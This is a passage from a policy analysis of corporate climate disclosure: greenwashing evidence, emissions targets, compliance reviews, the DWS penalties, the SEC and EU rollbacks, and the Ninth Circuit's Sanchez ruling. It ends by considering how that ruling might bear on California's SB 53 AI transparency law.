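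A count of terms such as "climate change" includes warnings as well as boasts, whereas the question put to GPT-3.5 mostly picks out favourable claims. Both studies therefore suggest that banks with optimistic reports lend more to polluters. But the different measures do not fully explain the disagreement, because an earlier version of the study by Giannetti and colleagues also counted keywords and found that high reporters lent about 4 per cent more to polluting industries. Gambacorta and colleagues studied fewer banks and only one year. They also measured tone with a general financial dictionary, so poor profits could make a report score as negative.

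Gambacorta and colleagues cite the European Central Bank's 2022 climate stress test, in which only 20 per cent of banks considered climate risk when deciding whether to lend. This suggests decoupling, with many banks describing climate policies that had not affected their lending decisions.

### Why the biggest polluters may write the most

Companies with poor environmental records may write more about the environment because investors and regulators ask them more questions. The banks that wrote most about sustainable lending had already lent more to polluting industries, and Giannetti and colleagues think such banks probably face more pressure to explain their plans. Their main comparison adjusts for borrowers' demand for credit and each bank's overall capacity to lend, but not for a bank's long-standing specialism in oil or aviation. They describe disclosure and lending as simultaneous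 choices "without a nexus of causality".

The bank study is compatible with the natural experiments in which reporting rules reduced emissions. Suppose Bank A makes 30 per cent of its loans to polluting industries and Bank B makes 10 per cent. Bank A faces more questions, so it writes ten pages on sustainable lending while Bank B writes two. If writing those pages led Bank A to reduce its share to 27 per cent, disclosure would have worked, but the bank that wrote more would still make a larger share of its loans to polluters.

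Even if these banks write so much because they are under pressure, their reports can mislead. Giannetti and colleagues found that banks that reported more received better environmental ratings from agencies such as MSCI and Sustainalytics. An investor who relies on reports or ratings to find a greener bank may choose one that lends more to polluters.

Banks' conduct matched their reports better where outsiders could see it. Banks that reported more underwrote more green bonds, which are public. Giannetti and colleagues also cite studies of large syndicated loans, which several banks make together and outsiders can observe more easily. In those studies, banks that had joined climate initiatives lent more to greener companies and charged them lower rates.

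Claims that nobody can check may also carry some information. *Demystifying Cheap Sustainability* (2026) models a company that can call itself sustainable at no cost and without proof. Some of its investors care only about financial returns, while others also want to own sustainable companies. Companies in the model do not always greenwash, so investors have reason to give a claim some weight, whereas in the simpler unravelling argument they disregard every claim they cannot check. But even if such claims are informative on average, investors cannot tell from them which companies are exaggerating.

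### Emissions targets that expired in 2020

A target with a number and a date is among the easiest climate promises to check. Lu, Kim and Jiang, in *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* (*Nature Climate Change*, 2025), followed 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020.

| Outcome | Companies | Share | News coverage of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target met | 633 | 61% | 14 articles |
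| Target missed | 88 | 8% | 3 companies covered |
| No outcome found | 320 | 31% | None |

The Finnish airline Finnair was one of the companies whose targets disappeared from their reporting. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that Finnair's financial statements for 2020 did not include its target for that year. The airline had instead set new targets of roughly halving its emissions by 2025 and reaching net zero by 2045.

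Between 8 and 39 per cent of the companies in the sample missed their targets, depending on what happened at the 320 without a known outcome. Companies that met their targets had more reason to publish the result, so the true rate is probably well above 8 per cent. Meeting a target is weak evidence of effort, since some targets were modest and the pandemic reduced many companies' activity in 2020.

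Companies rarely drew attention to missed targets. Lu and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed theirs. Only 26 of these reports acknowledged the failure, 16 of them in plain words such as "missing". None of the 88 companies issued a press release about missing its target, whereas Lu and colleagues found 12 about targets that companies had met. Three failures reached the news, and the companies had admitted all three in their own reports, so journalists do not seem to have uncovered any independently.

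Lu and colleagues also found no significant change in share prices or trading volumes when outcomes became known. Companies that missed their targets saw no significant worsening in their environmental ratings or the tone of their press coverage, and no significant change in shareholder proposals. Share prices may have held steady because investors already expected the result, since many companies publish emissions every year and a large shortfall would have been visible before 2020. That would not explain why ratings stayed the same. New targets, by contrast, attracted wide press coverage, and rating agencies treated them as good news. A company could therefore gain from announcing a target and lose little by missing it.

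How easily readers can find the results matters, as well as whether a company publishes figures or narrative. A numerical target does not discipline a company if readers have to search for the outcome, whereas British companies' emissions figures were easy to find in their annual reports. Lu and colleagues suggest that companies announce emissions on fixed dates, as they do earnings, to draw attention to the outcomes of their targets.

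### The end of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance and silence about climate goals

Banks can also withdraw from a promise before its deadline. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in 2021 under the UN Environment Programme's Finance Initiative to help banks cut the emissions they financed and support a move to net zero by 2050. It had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Members began to leave in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. Some American lawmakers alleged that membership broke antitrust law, according to Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025). The remaining members voted to end the alliance, and it closed on 3 October 2025, but its guidance stayed available to banks.

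Asset managers also retreated. Their net-zero initiative suspended its activities in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left. In October, the initiative stopped asking members to commit to aligning their portfolios with net zero by 2050, according to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025).

Leaving a climate alliance does not necessarily change a bank's lending. The Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* reports that, of six large American banks, Wells Fargo dropped its net-zero goal and its interim targets for 2030, while the other five kept theirs. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, considers the remaining targets too weak to meet global climate goals. Membership was voluntary, so banks could leave once it became politically and legally awkward. Their departure does not show whether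 membership ever changed their lending. Finding that out would require loan records from before and after.

Some companies may keep their climate goals but stop talking about them, a practice often called greenhushing. There is little direct evidence of how common this is. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that 84 per cent of the large American companies in the S&P 500 still disclosed a climate target in 2025, but warns that many of these targets are at risk. That figure counts companies with at least one published target, so it would not fall if a company replaced an ambitious target with an easier one or stopped mentioning its target outside its annual filings.

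A company's silence about a goal is also hard to interpret. The company may have given up on the goal, or it may still be working on it but fear a lawsuit or a political attack if it says so. Readers cannot tell which from its reports alone, but they can if the company must publish emissions figures every year, whether or not it mentions its goals.

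## Reviews of compliance, report quality and enforcement

Regulators and researchers who read companies' climate filings found that few large companies reported everything, though most reported something. Descriptions of governance often had less substance than companies claimed. In France, nearly half of the unlisted companies subject to a carbon-reporting law filed nothing in eight years. The German asset manager DWS paid penalties under general laws against misleading investors, not under a climate reporting rule.

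### Coverage of the TCFD's eleven disclosures

In its last status report, the TCFD (2023) found that 58 per cent of companies made at least five of the eleven recommended disclosures for the 2022 financial year, up from 18 per cent in 2020. Only 4 per cent made all eleven. Companies made an average of 5.3 disclosures, up from 3.2 two years earlier, according to Manifest's *TCFD Climate Disclosures* (2023).

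The task force reviewed 1,365 large companies. Leggieri (2023), an analyst at the research firm Verdantix, notes that 90 per cent made at least one of the eleven disclosures, but that the share making all eleven had not risen in a year and disclosure of scenario analysis lagged behind the rest. Disclosure of climate risks and opportunities, board oversight, and targets has risen most since 2020, each by about 25 percentage points.

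In a 2022 survey, asset managers and asset owners told the TCFD that their biggest difficulty in reporting was insufficient information from the companies they invested in. They had some incentive to blame others for gaps in their own reports, but their complaint is consistent with the low coverage of scenario analysis.

### British companies' claims and the regulators' checks

British regulators counted disclosures and also compared companies' claims with their reports. The FCA's *Review of TCFD-aligned disclosures by premium listed commercial companies* (2022) covers the first reports under the London listing rule. The FCA counted the claims of 171 companies, then read the reports of 31 of them closely. For the two governance disclosures, a company passed if it had clearly followed at least some of the task force's guidance.

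| Disclosure | Companies claiming consistency with the TCFD | What the FCA found in 31 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Board oversight | 98% | About two-thirds passed |
| Management's role | 98% | About half passed |
| Resilience under climate scenarios | 76% | About two-thirds gave a result, often only in words |
| Greenhouse gas emissions | 89% | Nearly all gave Scopes 1 and 2, and about two-thirds gave Scope 3 |

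Companies overclaimed most about management's role, which is disclosed only in narrative form. They were more willing to admit having no scenario analysis, probably because readers can see when a result is missing, while a brief description of a committee can pass for a disclosure. The comparison is rough because the last two rows show only whether a company gave a result, not how good it was.

The reports had nevertheless improved. In their 2020 reports, before the rule applied, only four of the 31 companies passed the assessment of what they disclosed about management's role. Emissions figures changed less, because an older rule already required them. The FCA also found net-zero statements in 80 per cent of the 171 annual reports and warned that some were unclear enough to mislead. It said it might act against companies that claimed consistency on the basis of very limited disclosures.

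In the same year, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees British company reporting, reviewed the reports of 25 larger companies, mostly in carbon-intensive industries. According to the law firm Travers Smith, the FRC concluded that the companies had "generally risen to the challenge". But only seven of the 25 quantified their resilience to climate scenarios.

Smaller and private companies did worse. The FRC (2025) reviewed the first mandatory reports from large private companies and companies on AIM, London's market for smaller firms, and found their quality inconsistent. The review covered 20 companies, according to the law firm Linklaters. Another law firm, Browne Jacobson, points out that several gave no analysis of their resilience, although the law required one.

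Fund managers must also publish climate reports on individual products. When the FCA (2025) checked 77 of these reports, only about half showed how all three required climate scenarios would affect the fund. Many were hard to find, and firms said that retail investors rarely responded to them. In this case, critics of mandated disclosure seem to have been right that few of the intended readers use it. In June 2026 the FCA proposed simpler rules that it expects to save firms about £20 million a year (*Simpler climate reporting rules could save firms £20m annually*, 2026).

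### The first two years of CSRD reports

EFRAG's *State of Play 2025* (2025) examined 656 of the first reports under the CSRD. EFRAG drafted the European standards, so it has a stake in how well they work. It used a generative AI system to read the reports and checked samples by hand.

The reports averaged 115 pages and ranged from about 25 to 440. Company size and the number of topics covered each explained only 3 or 4 per cent of the variation in length. Some of the longer reports repeated themselves. Readers could compare companies' lists of important topics fairly well, but the detail under each topic varied widely. For example, 55 per cent of companies said they had a climate transition plan, but many did not clearly set out all the elements such a plan should contain.

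Readers can also learn very little from a common figure. In a hand-checked sample of 50 companies, 78 per cent disclosed how many severe human rights incidents had occurred in their own operations, and almost all of those reported none. A company can report zero because it investigated complaints thoroughly and found nothing, or because it never looked. This is less of a problem for emissions figures, because a company can calculate much of its total from fuel and electricity bills.

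EFRAG's *State of Play 2026* (2026) covers 905 reports from the second year. Companies identified an average of 6.4 topics out of ten as material but set measurable targets for only 3.3 of them. The share with a climate transition plan rose to 69 per cent. But only 554 companies appear in both samples, so part of the rise may come from differences in which companies were included.

More than two-thirds of companies gave figures on pollution, water, biodiversity and waste only for the company as a whole. That limits the plant-by-plant comparison that seems to have worked among American factories.

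Every report in EFRAG's samples had outside assurance, but mostly of the weaker, "limited" kind. PwC's *Insights from the first 100 CSRD reports* found that one company chose the stronger "reasonable" assurance for its whole report. Very few assurance providers qualified their conclusions, though some drew attention to uncertain measurements and the difficulty of comparing companies. PwC itself sells assurance. According to OneStop ESG's *Early CSRD Reports Show EU Sustainability Disclosure Becoming More Standardised*, PwC and the other three largest accounting firms do most of this work.

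A clean conclusion is therefore weak evidence that a report is good. It also does not show that the company manages its risks well, since a practitioner can confirm that a board committee met four times without asking whether the committee changed anything.

### French companies that never filed

Since 2012, French companies with more than 500 employees have had to publish a report on their emissions and a plan to reduce them. Bourveau, Garel and Romec (2024), in *Mandatory Carbon Disclosure*, identified 2,124 unlisted companies that the law covered. Only 1,137 of them, about 53 per cent, filed a report between 2014 and 2021, although the law required an update every three years, and later every four.

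At the end of 2015, the government introduced the first fine for failing to file, set at €1,500. In 2019 it raised the maximum fine to €10,000, about 0.003 per cent of the average non-filer's annual sales. Bourveau and colleagues found no sign that the responsible agency or the courts actively enforced the law. The maximum rose to €50,000 in October 2023, after the period they studied.

About 70 per cent of the largest tenth of companies filed, against about 20 per cent of the smallest tenth. Companies in carbon-intensive industries were less likely to file than others of similar size and age. A weakly enforced mandate therefore missed many of the companies whose emissions mattered most, much as voluntary reporting would.

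All the companies that filed gave Scope 1 and 2 figures, but only about half explained how they had calculated them. Nearly all included a plan to cut direct emissions, but three-quarters of these plans contained no numbers. Only 17 per cent of companies gave a time frame, and 2 per cent mentioned an external audit. Bourveau and colleagues found larger emissions cuts at companies whose plans included numbers. They could test this only on the minority of companies that filed at least twice, and these may already have been the most committed to cutting emissions.

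Small fines do not fully explain the missing reports, because most companies in Britain comply with a similar duty that has no dedicated penalty. Since April 2019, large private companies there have had to publish their energy use, the related emissions and what they did to save energy. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Streamlined Energy and Carbon Reporting (SECR) framework Post-Implementation Review* (2026) estimates from companies' own answers that 14 to 23 per cent of those covered fail to comply. An automated search found no emissions figure in 34 per cent of the accounts that should have had one, but it could not read some scanned documents.

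Even 34 per cent would be better than the French result. The most likely reason for the difference is that British companies put the information in their annual reports, which directors approve and the FRC can review, while French companies upload it to the website of an agency that few investors follow. Cost may also matter, since British companies spend an average of £7,100 a year on this reporting. If a French report cost about as much, paying the original €1,500 fine would have been cheaper than filing.

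### Metered energy use and survey answers

The British review also allows a rare comparison between what companies say a rule changed and what they measurably did. Its evaluators matched electricity and gas meter records to company data and compared businesses under the rule with a weighted group outside it. They estimated that the rule cut energy use by 4.5 per cent in 2020 and 6.2 per cent in 2021. The result for 2022 was less clear, so the effect may have faded, as the effect of Britain's 2013 emissions rule did.

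No listed companies remained in the meter analysis, so if the savings are real, pressure from share prices cannot have been the main cause. That favours internal measurement as the explanation. But the estimates are very uncertain. On a cautious version, the savings were 1.5 per cent in 2020 and 2.2 per cent in 2021. The government also raised its energy tax on businesses in the month the rule began, which may account for part of the estimated savings.

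In the evaluators' telephone survey, 61 per cent of complying companies reported more interest from the boardroom. Only 33 per cent said that reporting had increased internal pressure to cut energy use and emissions, and 25 per cent said it had reduced their energy use.

The survey is hard to reconcile with the central estimate from the meter data. If a quarter of companies made all the savings, and used as much energy on average as the others, they would have had to cut their use by 18 to 25 per cent. The cautious estimate would require cuts of only 6 to 9 per cent, which is easier to believe. Managers may also have failed to connect some savings with the rule.

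Surveys and interviews tend to attract people who care about the subject, and respondents may give answers that make their company look good. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero acknowledges that committed companies may have been more likely to respond, though critics may also have been. Many people who tested the questionnaire could not separate the rule's effect from other influences.

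Firms interviewed by their regulator may also have a reason to praise its rules. In 2025, fund managers and insurers told the FCA, which supervises them, that its rules had helped them build climate risk into their strategies. The FCA spoke to only seven firms, along with trade associations. The firms' accounts suggest how a rule might change management, but they are much weaker evidence than direct measurements.

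### The DWS case

DWS, an asset manager majority-owned by Deutsche Bank, paid penalties in two countries for overstating how much it considered environmental, social and governance (ESG) factors. In its annual report for 2020, DWS classed €459 billion, more than half of the assets it managed, as "ESG integrated". In its report for 2021, it dropped that category and counted about €115 billion as ESG assets under a new definition.

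The case began with Desiree Fixler, DWS's head of sustainability, whom the company dismissed in March 2021, just before the 2020 report came out. That August, the *Wall Street Journal* published her allegation that DWS had exaggerated its use of ESG criteria, along with evidence from internal documents. American and German authorities investigated, and German police searched the company's offices in May 2022. Its chief executive announced his resignation the next day.

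In September 2023 the SEC imposed a $19 million penalty on DWS's American subsidiary, which neither admitted nor denied the findings. The subsidiary had told clients that it followed a specific policy for including ESG factors in its research and investment recommendations. The SEC found that the subsidiary had failed to carry out parts of that policy adequately from August 2018 until late 2021. A regulator could prove this decoupling of policy from practice because the company had described a definite process and its own records showed whether staff followed it.

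Frankfurt prosecutors fined DWS a further €25 million in April 2025 over broader claims, including that it was a "leader" in ESG and that ESG was an integral part of its "DNA". These claims would be hard to disprove from published reports alone, but the prosecutors had access to internal files and concluded that the claims did not match reality.

Neither penalty was for breaking a sustainability reporting rule. The SEC relied on the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which prohibits advisers from misleading clients and requires them to have adequate compliance procedures. The German investigation was initially into suspected investment fraud. The authorities could check DWS's published claims against its practice, but many of the claims were marketing that no climate rule required, and a former executive had to reveal that the practice didn't match them. Together, the penalties came to less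 than 2 per cent of DWS's annual revenue, and the second arrived more than three and a half years after Fixler's allegations became public.

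## Repeal and litigation: the SEC rule, the EU cutback and the California cases

Three of the largest climate disclosure regimes have shrunk since 2024. The SEC suspended its rule before any company had reported under it and now proposes to repeal it. The EU has exempted about 90% of the companies the CSRD was due to cover. In November 2026 a federal appeals court blocked California's narrative climate-risk law and its Scope 3 requirement, but let the state collect Scope 1 and 2 figures. None of these reversals rested on evidence that disclosure had failed to change conduct, although the court objected that California had not shown the parts it blocked would reduce emissions. The ruling matters for SB 53 because much of what that law requires AI developers to publish resembles the risk narratives the court rejected.

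### The SEC rule from adoption to proposed repeal

The SEC adopted its climate rule in March 2024 by three votes to two, and states and business groups sued at once. Their cases were combined as *Iowa v. SEC* in the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The commission suspended the rule on 4 April 2024 while the litigation ran. A change of president then gave the commission a new majority, and on 27 March 2025 it stopped defending the rule (Deloitte, *SEC Proposes Rescission of Climate Disclosure Rule*, 2026).

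The rule was suspended at the time but had not been repealed, and the SEC asked the court to decide whether it was lawful, according to LexBlog (2026). A ruling against the rule would have spared the SEC the public notice, comment period and written justification that a repeal requires. Instead, on 12 September 2025, the court put the case on hold until the SEC either changed or repealed the rule through that procedure or resumed defending it, according to Venable's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026).

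On 29 May 2026, the SEC proposed repealing its entire climate disclosure rule. Dewey (2026) separates the commission's legal argument from its policy argument in *SEC Climate Rescission*, an analysis from Harvard. On the law, the SEC argues that Congress let it require only disclosures comparable to those listed in the securities laws of 1933 and 1934, which do not mention climate. On policy, it argues that climate disclosure strays far from the purposes of those laws. It also expects the rule to be costly and to discourage companies from listing their shares.

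Comments closed on 3 August. Public pension managers opposed the repeal, telling the SEC that the rule would give them information they cannot always get elsewhere (Chemnick 2026, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*). A coalition of state financial officers supported the repeal. West Kentucky Star's *Financial officers applaud climate rule rescission* gives an estimate that it will save companies more than $7.9 billion in costs, none of which they have had to pay yet.

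The SEC does not appear to have taken a final vote by early December 2026. If it repeals the rule, it may face another lawsuit, since investor advocates question whether the reversal is legal, according to Law360's *SEC Climate Rule Reversal May Spark Fresh Lawsuit*.

### What an unused rule can show about companies

No company ever reported under the SEC's rule, so nobody can say whether it would have changed what companies do. Some may have prepared for it after the SEC proposed it in 2022, as European companies seem to have done before the NFRD took effect. But many large American companies were preparing for the CSRD and California's two laws in the same years, so researchers would struggle to isolate a response to the SEC's rule.

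Under the rule, large companies would have had few new emissions figures to publish. Nearly 90 per cent of S&P 500 companies already report Scope 1 and 2 emissions and nearly 70 per cent report Scope 3, according to EDF (2026), an American environmental group. The rule could still have reduced emissions, since some of the British evidence suggests that a mandate can lead companies to cut them even when their figures are already public.

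The repeal may provide a useful test of whether the threat of a federal mandate kept companies reporting voluntarily. If they stop publishing emissions or paying for assurance once no mandate is in prospect, it probably did. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of losing that threat from the effect of political pressure, which has led some companies to say less about climate.

Companies would still have some disclosure duties after a repeal. Guidance the SEC issued in 2010 stays in place, and Venable notes that general securities rules still require listed companies to disclose material climate information. A company that misleads investors about climate would therefore still risk a penalty, but it would not have to publish comparable emissions figures or describe how its board oversees climate risk.

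The episode mainly shows how vulnerable an agency's rule is to a change of government. The SEC spent two years writing the rule, and a new majority voted once to stop defending it in court. SB 53 is a statute, so no state agency can repeal it. Any extra reporting duties that New York's new AI office adds by regulation will be less protected from repeal.

### How the EU narrowed the CSRD

In February 2025, when the first companies were just beginning to publish reports under the CSRD, the European Commission proposed to cut it back as part of a package called the Omnibus. Lawmakers first postponed reporting by two years for companies that had not yet started, then agreed on permanent changes in Directive 2026/470, published in February 2026.

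The CSRD now applies only to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover, perhaps a tenth of the 50,000 or so that the original directive would have covered. Some companies that had already reported no longer have to. The revised directive keeps double materiality, but it drops the planned standards for individual industries and the planned move from limited to reasonable assurance. It also lets smaller suppliers refuse to give reporting companies more information than a simpler voluntary standard contains.

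Supporters of the cut mainly cited cost and competitiveness. In his 2024 report on the European economy, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, had called sustainability reporting a major regulatory burden. Smaller companies complained that larger customers were passing the work down to them through long questionnaires. The first reports were long, which gave the case for the cut some support.

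Opponents argued that investors and banks would lose comparable data on thousands of companies. The European Central Bank warned in 2025 that a much narrower scope would make climate-related financial risks harder to assess. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, criticised the Commission later that year for preparing the proposal without a proper impact assessment or wide consultation.

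The thresholds are also poorly matched to environmental harm. A cement maker with 900 employees, a turnover of €500 million and emissions of 3 million tonnes a year would fall outside the directive. A supermarket chain with 1,500 employees, the same turnover and a small fraction of the emissions would have to report. The public would still get verified emissions for the cement maker's plants from the EU's emissions trading register, but would lose the company's targets, its transition plan and its account of emissions at suppliers.

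Companies that the EU rules still cover will have less to report. In December 2025, EFRAG sent the Commission revised ESRS with about 61 per cent fewer mandatory items, though the standards still include disclosure of gross Scope 1, 2 and 3 emissions. The revised standards need an act of the Commission to take legal effect and are meant to apply from the 2027 financial year. The first reports, for 2024 and 2025, therefore follow longer standards than later reports will.

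Weak legal foundations do not explain Europe's retreat. *The Divergence of Mandatory Climate Disclosure*, a comparison of American and European law, finds a firmer legal basis for climate reporting in Europe. It points out that the EU's treaties require lawmakers to build environmental protection into other policies, whereas the SEC has no general authority over the environment. The EU's legislature still cut the law a little over three years after passing it.

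Timing is a better explanation. Companies know what a report costs as soon as they prepare one, while researchers need several years of data to detect any change in conduct. The costs also fall on a limited number of companies with a strong incentive to lobby, while the benefits are spread thinly among investors and the public. Fung and colleagues argued in 2004 that this imbalance erodes disclosure rules unless organised users defend them. Such users may be necessary, but they were not enough to protect the SEC rule or the CSRD, both of which investors defended.

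### The three tests for compelled speech

California's laws face a different threat, a challenge under the First Amendment to the US Constitution. The amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, so a company that must publish a report can argue that the state is forcing it to speak. How strong a justification the state needs depends on the kind of speech.

Commercial speech, such as advertising and product labels, gets less protection than other speech. A state can usually compel it if the law passes intermediate scrutiny, which requires the law to directly advance a substantial state interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. An easier test, named after the 1985 Supreme Court case *Zauderer*, applies to commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". Noncommercial speech gets strict scrutiny, which few laws pass.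 The state must have a compelling interest and show that no less restrictive law would serve it.

California required a warning that the weedkiller glyphosate was a known carcinogen, because one international agency had classified it as a probable one. The Ninth Circuit (2023), the federal appeals court for California and other western states, found the warning unconstitutional. It refused to apply the easier test because the warning was not "uncontroversial", as scientists had reached no consensus that glyphosate causes cancer.

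| Test | What the state must show | Use in the California climate case |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | The disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, serves a legitimate interest and is not unduly burdensome | The court did not decide whether it applied |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is reasonably tailored to it | Scope 1 and 2 figures, which likely pass |
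| Strict scrutiny | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | Scope 3 figures and SB 261's risk reports, which likely fail |

### Why Scope 1 and 2 figures survived in Sanchez

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued over SB 253 and SB 261 in 2024. SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 covers about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). In August 2025, District Judge Otis Wright refused to block either law. In November 2025, the Ninth Circuit paused SB 261 during the appeal, about six weeks before the first risk reports were due. The business groups then withdrew an emergency application to the Supreme Court, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez*.

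The Ninth Circuit ruled on 9 November 2026, the day before the first emissions reports under SB 253 were due. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the majority, treated Scope 1 and 2 figures as commercial speech because they are facts about a company's own operations and bear on investors' decisions. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes her comparison of emissions disclosures to "product warnings in capital markets". A company that reports its emissions does not have to accept blame for them or endorse the state's climate policy.

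The majority accepted two of the three interests California offered to justify the requirement: giving investors accurate information and reducing emissions. On emissions, it credited studies that found cuts of about 7 to 8 per cent under mandatory reporting, so natural experiments helped decide a constitutional question. This evidence could be challenged at trial, because the effect of the British rule faded after about two years.

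The court rejected the state's third interest, which was preventing misleading speech. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), California argued that some companies mislead consumers by advertising climate commitments while lobbying against climate laws. The court answered that such conduct is not inherently misleading, and that the state had not shown that it is routine for companies that talk about climate to mislead people. Most research on greenwashing would not show this either, because it has found vague or selective statements rather than false ones.

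Judge Mark Bennett dissented on this part of the case and would have blocked SB 253 as well, according to the Reuters report *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026). The requirement to disclose Scope 1 and 2 figures therefore survived by two votes to one. The business groups had argued in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Opening Brief Chamber v. Randolph C.D. Cal* (2025) that neither law regulates commercial speech. If a higher court accepted this argument, it would probably apply strict scrutiny to the Scope 1 and 2 requirement too.

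### Why Scope 3 figures and risk reports failed

The majority applied strict scrutiny to the Scope 3 reporting requirement. Other parties produce these emissions, so the majority thought that reporting them was too remote from the company's own business to count as commercial speech. Companies would have to collect the figures from third parties or estimate them from industry averages, and the majority doubted that either method was accurate enough to justify the burden. California had also submitted no relevant evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

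The business groups argued that the state could estimate companies' emissions itself instead of making them report, and the court's response depended on the level of scrutiny. It rejected the argument for Scopes 1 and 2, under intermediate scrutiny, but accepted state estimates as a less burdensome alternative for Scope 3, under strict scrutiny.

If the ruling stands, companies could reduce the emissions they report to California by moving work to suppliers, as some British companies seem to have done. California could use the British findings at trial to argue that Scope 3 reporting protects the cuts in Scopes 1 and 2. The court's doubts about accuracy would still apply to that argument, because the findings also rely largely on estimates.

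All three judges agreed that SB 261 was likely unconstitutional. The court saw the law's risk reports as predictions about future legislation, lawsuits and damage to reputation, mixed with value judgements about how climate change should influence a company's strategy. It also thought California had less restrictive options, because the state could encourage companies to report voluntarily or regulate emissions directly.

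This part of the ruling is harder to reconcile with the majority's reasoning on emissions. Investors arguably care more about a company's financial risks than about its emissions, and securities law has long required listed companies to discuss uncertain future risks. The decisive difference between SB 253 and SB 261 seems to be that emissions figures are facts and the risk reports are opinions. Unlike the risk discussions that accompany the sale of securities, SB 261 applied to companies whether or not they sold any to the public, but SB 253 also covers private companies, so this does not seem to explain why the majority treated the two laws differently.

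The requirement to disclose Scope 3 totals failed in court, even though these are numbers, because they describe other companies' conduct and often rest on estimates. Under the First Amendment, requiring a company to disclose a measured fact about itself appears to be much safer than requiring an estimate about others or a judgement about the future.

### What the ruling left open

The Ninth Circuit decided only whether the business groups were likely to win, because they had asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that blocks a law while a case proceeds. Judge Wright still has to rule on the merits, and both sides can submit new evidence.

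He must also decide whether the Scope 3 requirement is severable, meaning the rest of SB 253 can stand without it. If it is not, Morrison Foerster expects California to lose the whole law for now, including the Scope 1 and 2 reports that companies have just prepared. California can reasonably argue that the other duties can operate alone, because Scope 3 reporting starts a year later than the rest and uses different data. The business groups can reply that Scope 3 usually makes up most of a company's emissions and that legislators might not have wanted a law without it.

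Either side could also ask a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal until about 23 November 2026, according to WilmerHale, but neither appears to have announced a petition by early December. The Supreme Court could still take the case. The Chamber of Commerce said after the ruling that it would seek permanent injunctions.

In the meantime, the case has removed one of the best chances to fill a gap in the research, which is the effect of narrative disclosure by itself. SB 261 would have required TCFD-style narratives from thousands of companies without requiring emissions figures. If SB 253 survives the severability decision, it may provide the opposite test, of figures without a narrative.

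### How the reasoning might apply to SB 53

*Sanchez* did not concern AI, so applying it to SB 53 is a matter of inference. The act requires developers to disclose both facts about their products and practices and judgements about dangers that have not yet occurred. The table sorts the act's main requirements by how closely they resemble what the court accepted or rejected.

| What SB 53 requires | Nearest climate requirement | Likely exposure (inference) |
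|---|---|---|
| A model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | Scope 1 and 2 figures | Low: facts about the developer's own product |
| The extent of third-party involvement in assessments | Scope 1 and 2 figures | Low: a record of what happened |
| Weight security, incident response and internal governance | SB 261's accounts of governance and risk management | Medium: existing practices, but described in evaluative terms |
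| Thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk | SB 261's climate scenarios | High: predictions on a contested question |
| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | SB 261's risk assessments | High for conclusions, lower for test results |
| Risks from the developer's internal use of its models | SB 261's risk assessments | High: predictions with no sale to a customer |

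California could argue that SB 53 is closer to ordinary commercial regulation than either climate law is. Developers sell access to most of the models they describe, so a transparency report resembles a product warning more closely than an emissions figure does. SB 53 also lets developers make their own judgements about risk. A developer that thinks its models pose little catastrophic risk can set its thresholds accordingly and explain why, whereas companies in the glyphosate case had to repeat a scientific conclusion they disputed.

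An earlier case about drug prices also helps California. Oregon required drug manufacturers to report on how they set and raised prices, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the law in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025). One judge dissented because he considered an account of pricing strategy noncommercial speech. The majority's decision suggests that a state can sometimes require a company to explain its own decisions as well as report figures.

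A developer challenging SB 53 would first point out that SB 261 failed in its entirety, although parts of it only required companies to describe how they govern and manage climate risk. At the hearing in January 2026, one judge asked how a company could describe its governance and risk systems without making evaluative judgements, according to JD Supra's *After Ninth Circuit’s SB 261 Oral Argument*. SB 53 requires much the same kind of description. Whether AI could cause mass deaths or escape its developer's control is also at least as disputed as the financial effects of climate change.

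The developer would also cite *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a case about social media. AEI's *Transparently Unconstitutional* (2024) explains that California had required large platforms to report whether and how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism and misinformation. Although these were the platforms' own policies, Judge Smith (2024) found for a unanimous panel that the requirement was likely unconstitutional, because it made companies take positions on intensely debated political subjects. The law also required statistics on content flagged in each category, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*. Asking for counts does little to protect a law from this objection if people disagree about what should be counted, so the objection could also apply to counts of dangerous model behaviour.

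This comparison is limited because the social media law pressured platforms over which users' opinions to remove, a sensitive matter under the First Amendment, while SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over software. A court could reasonably treat a developer's account of how it protects model weights as a description of a security practice with no political message.

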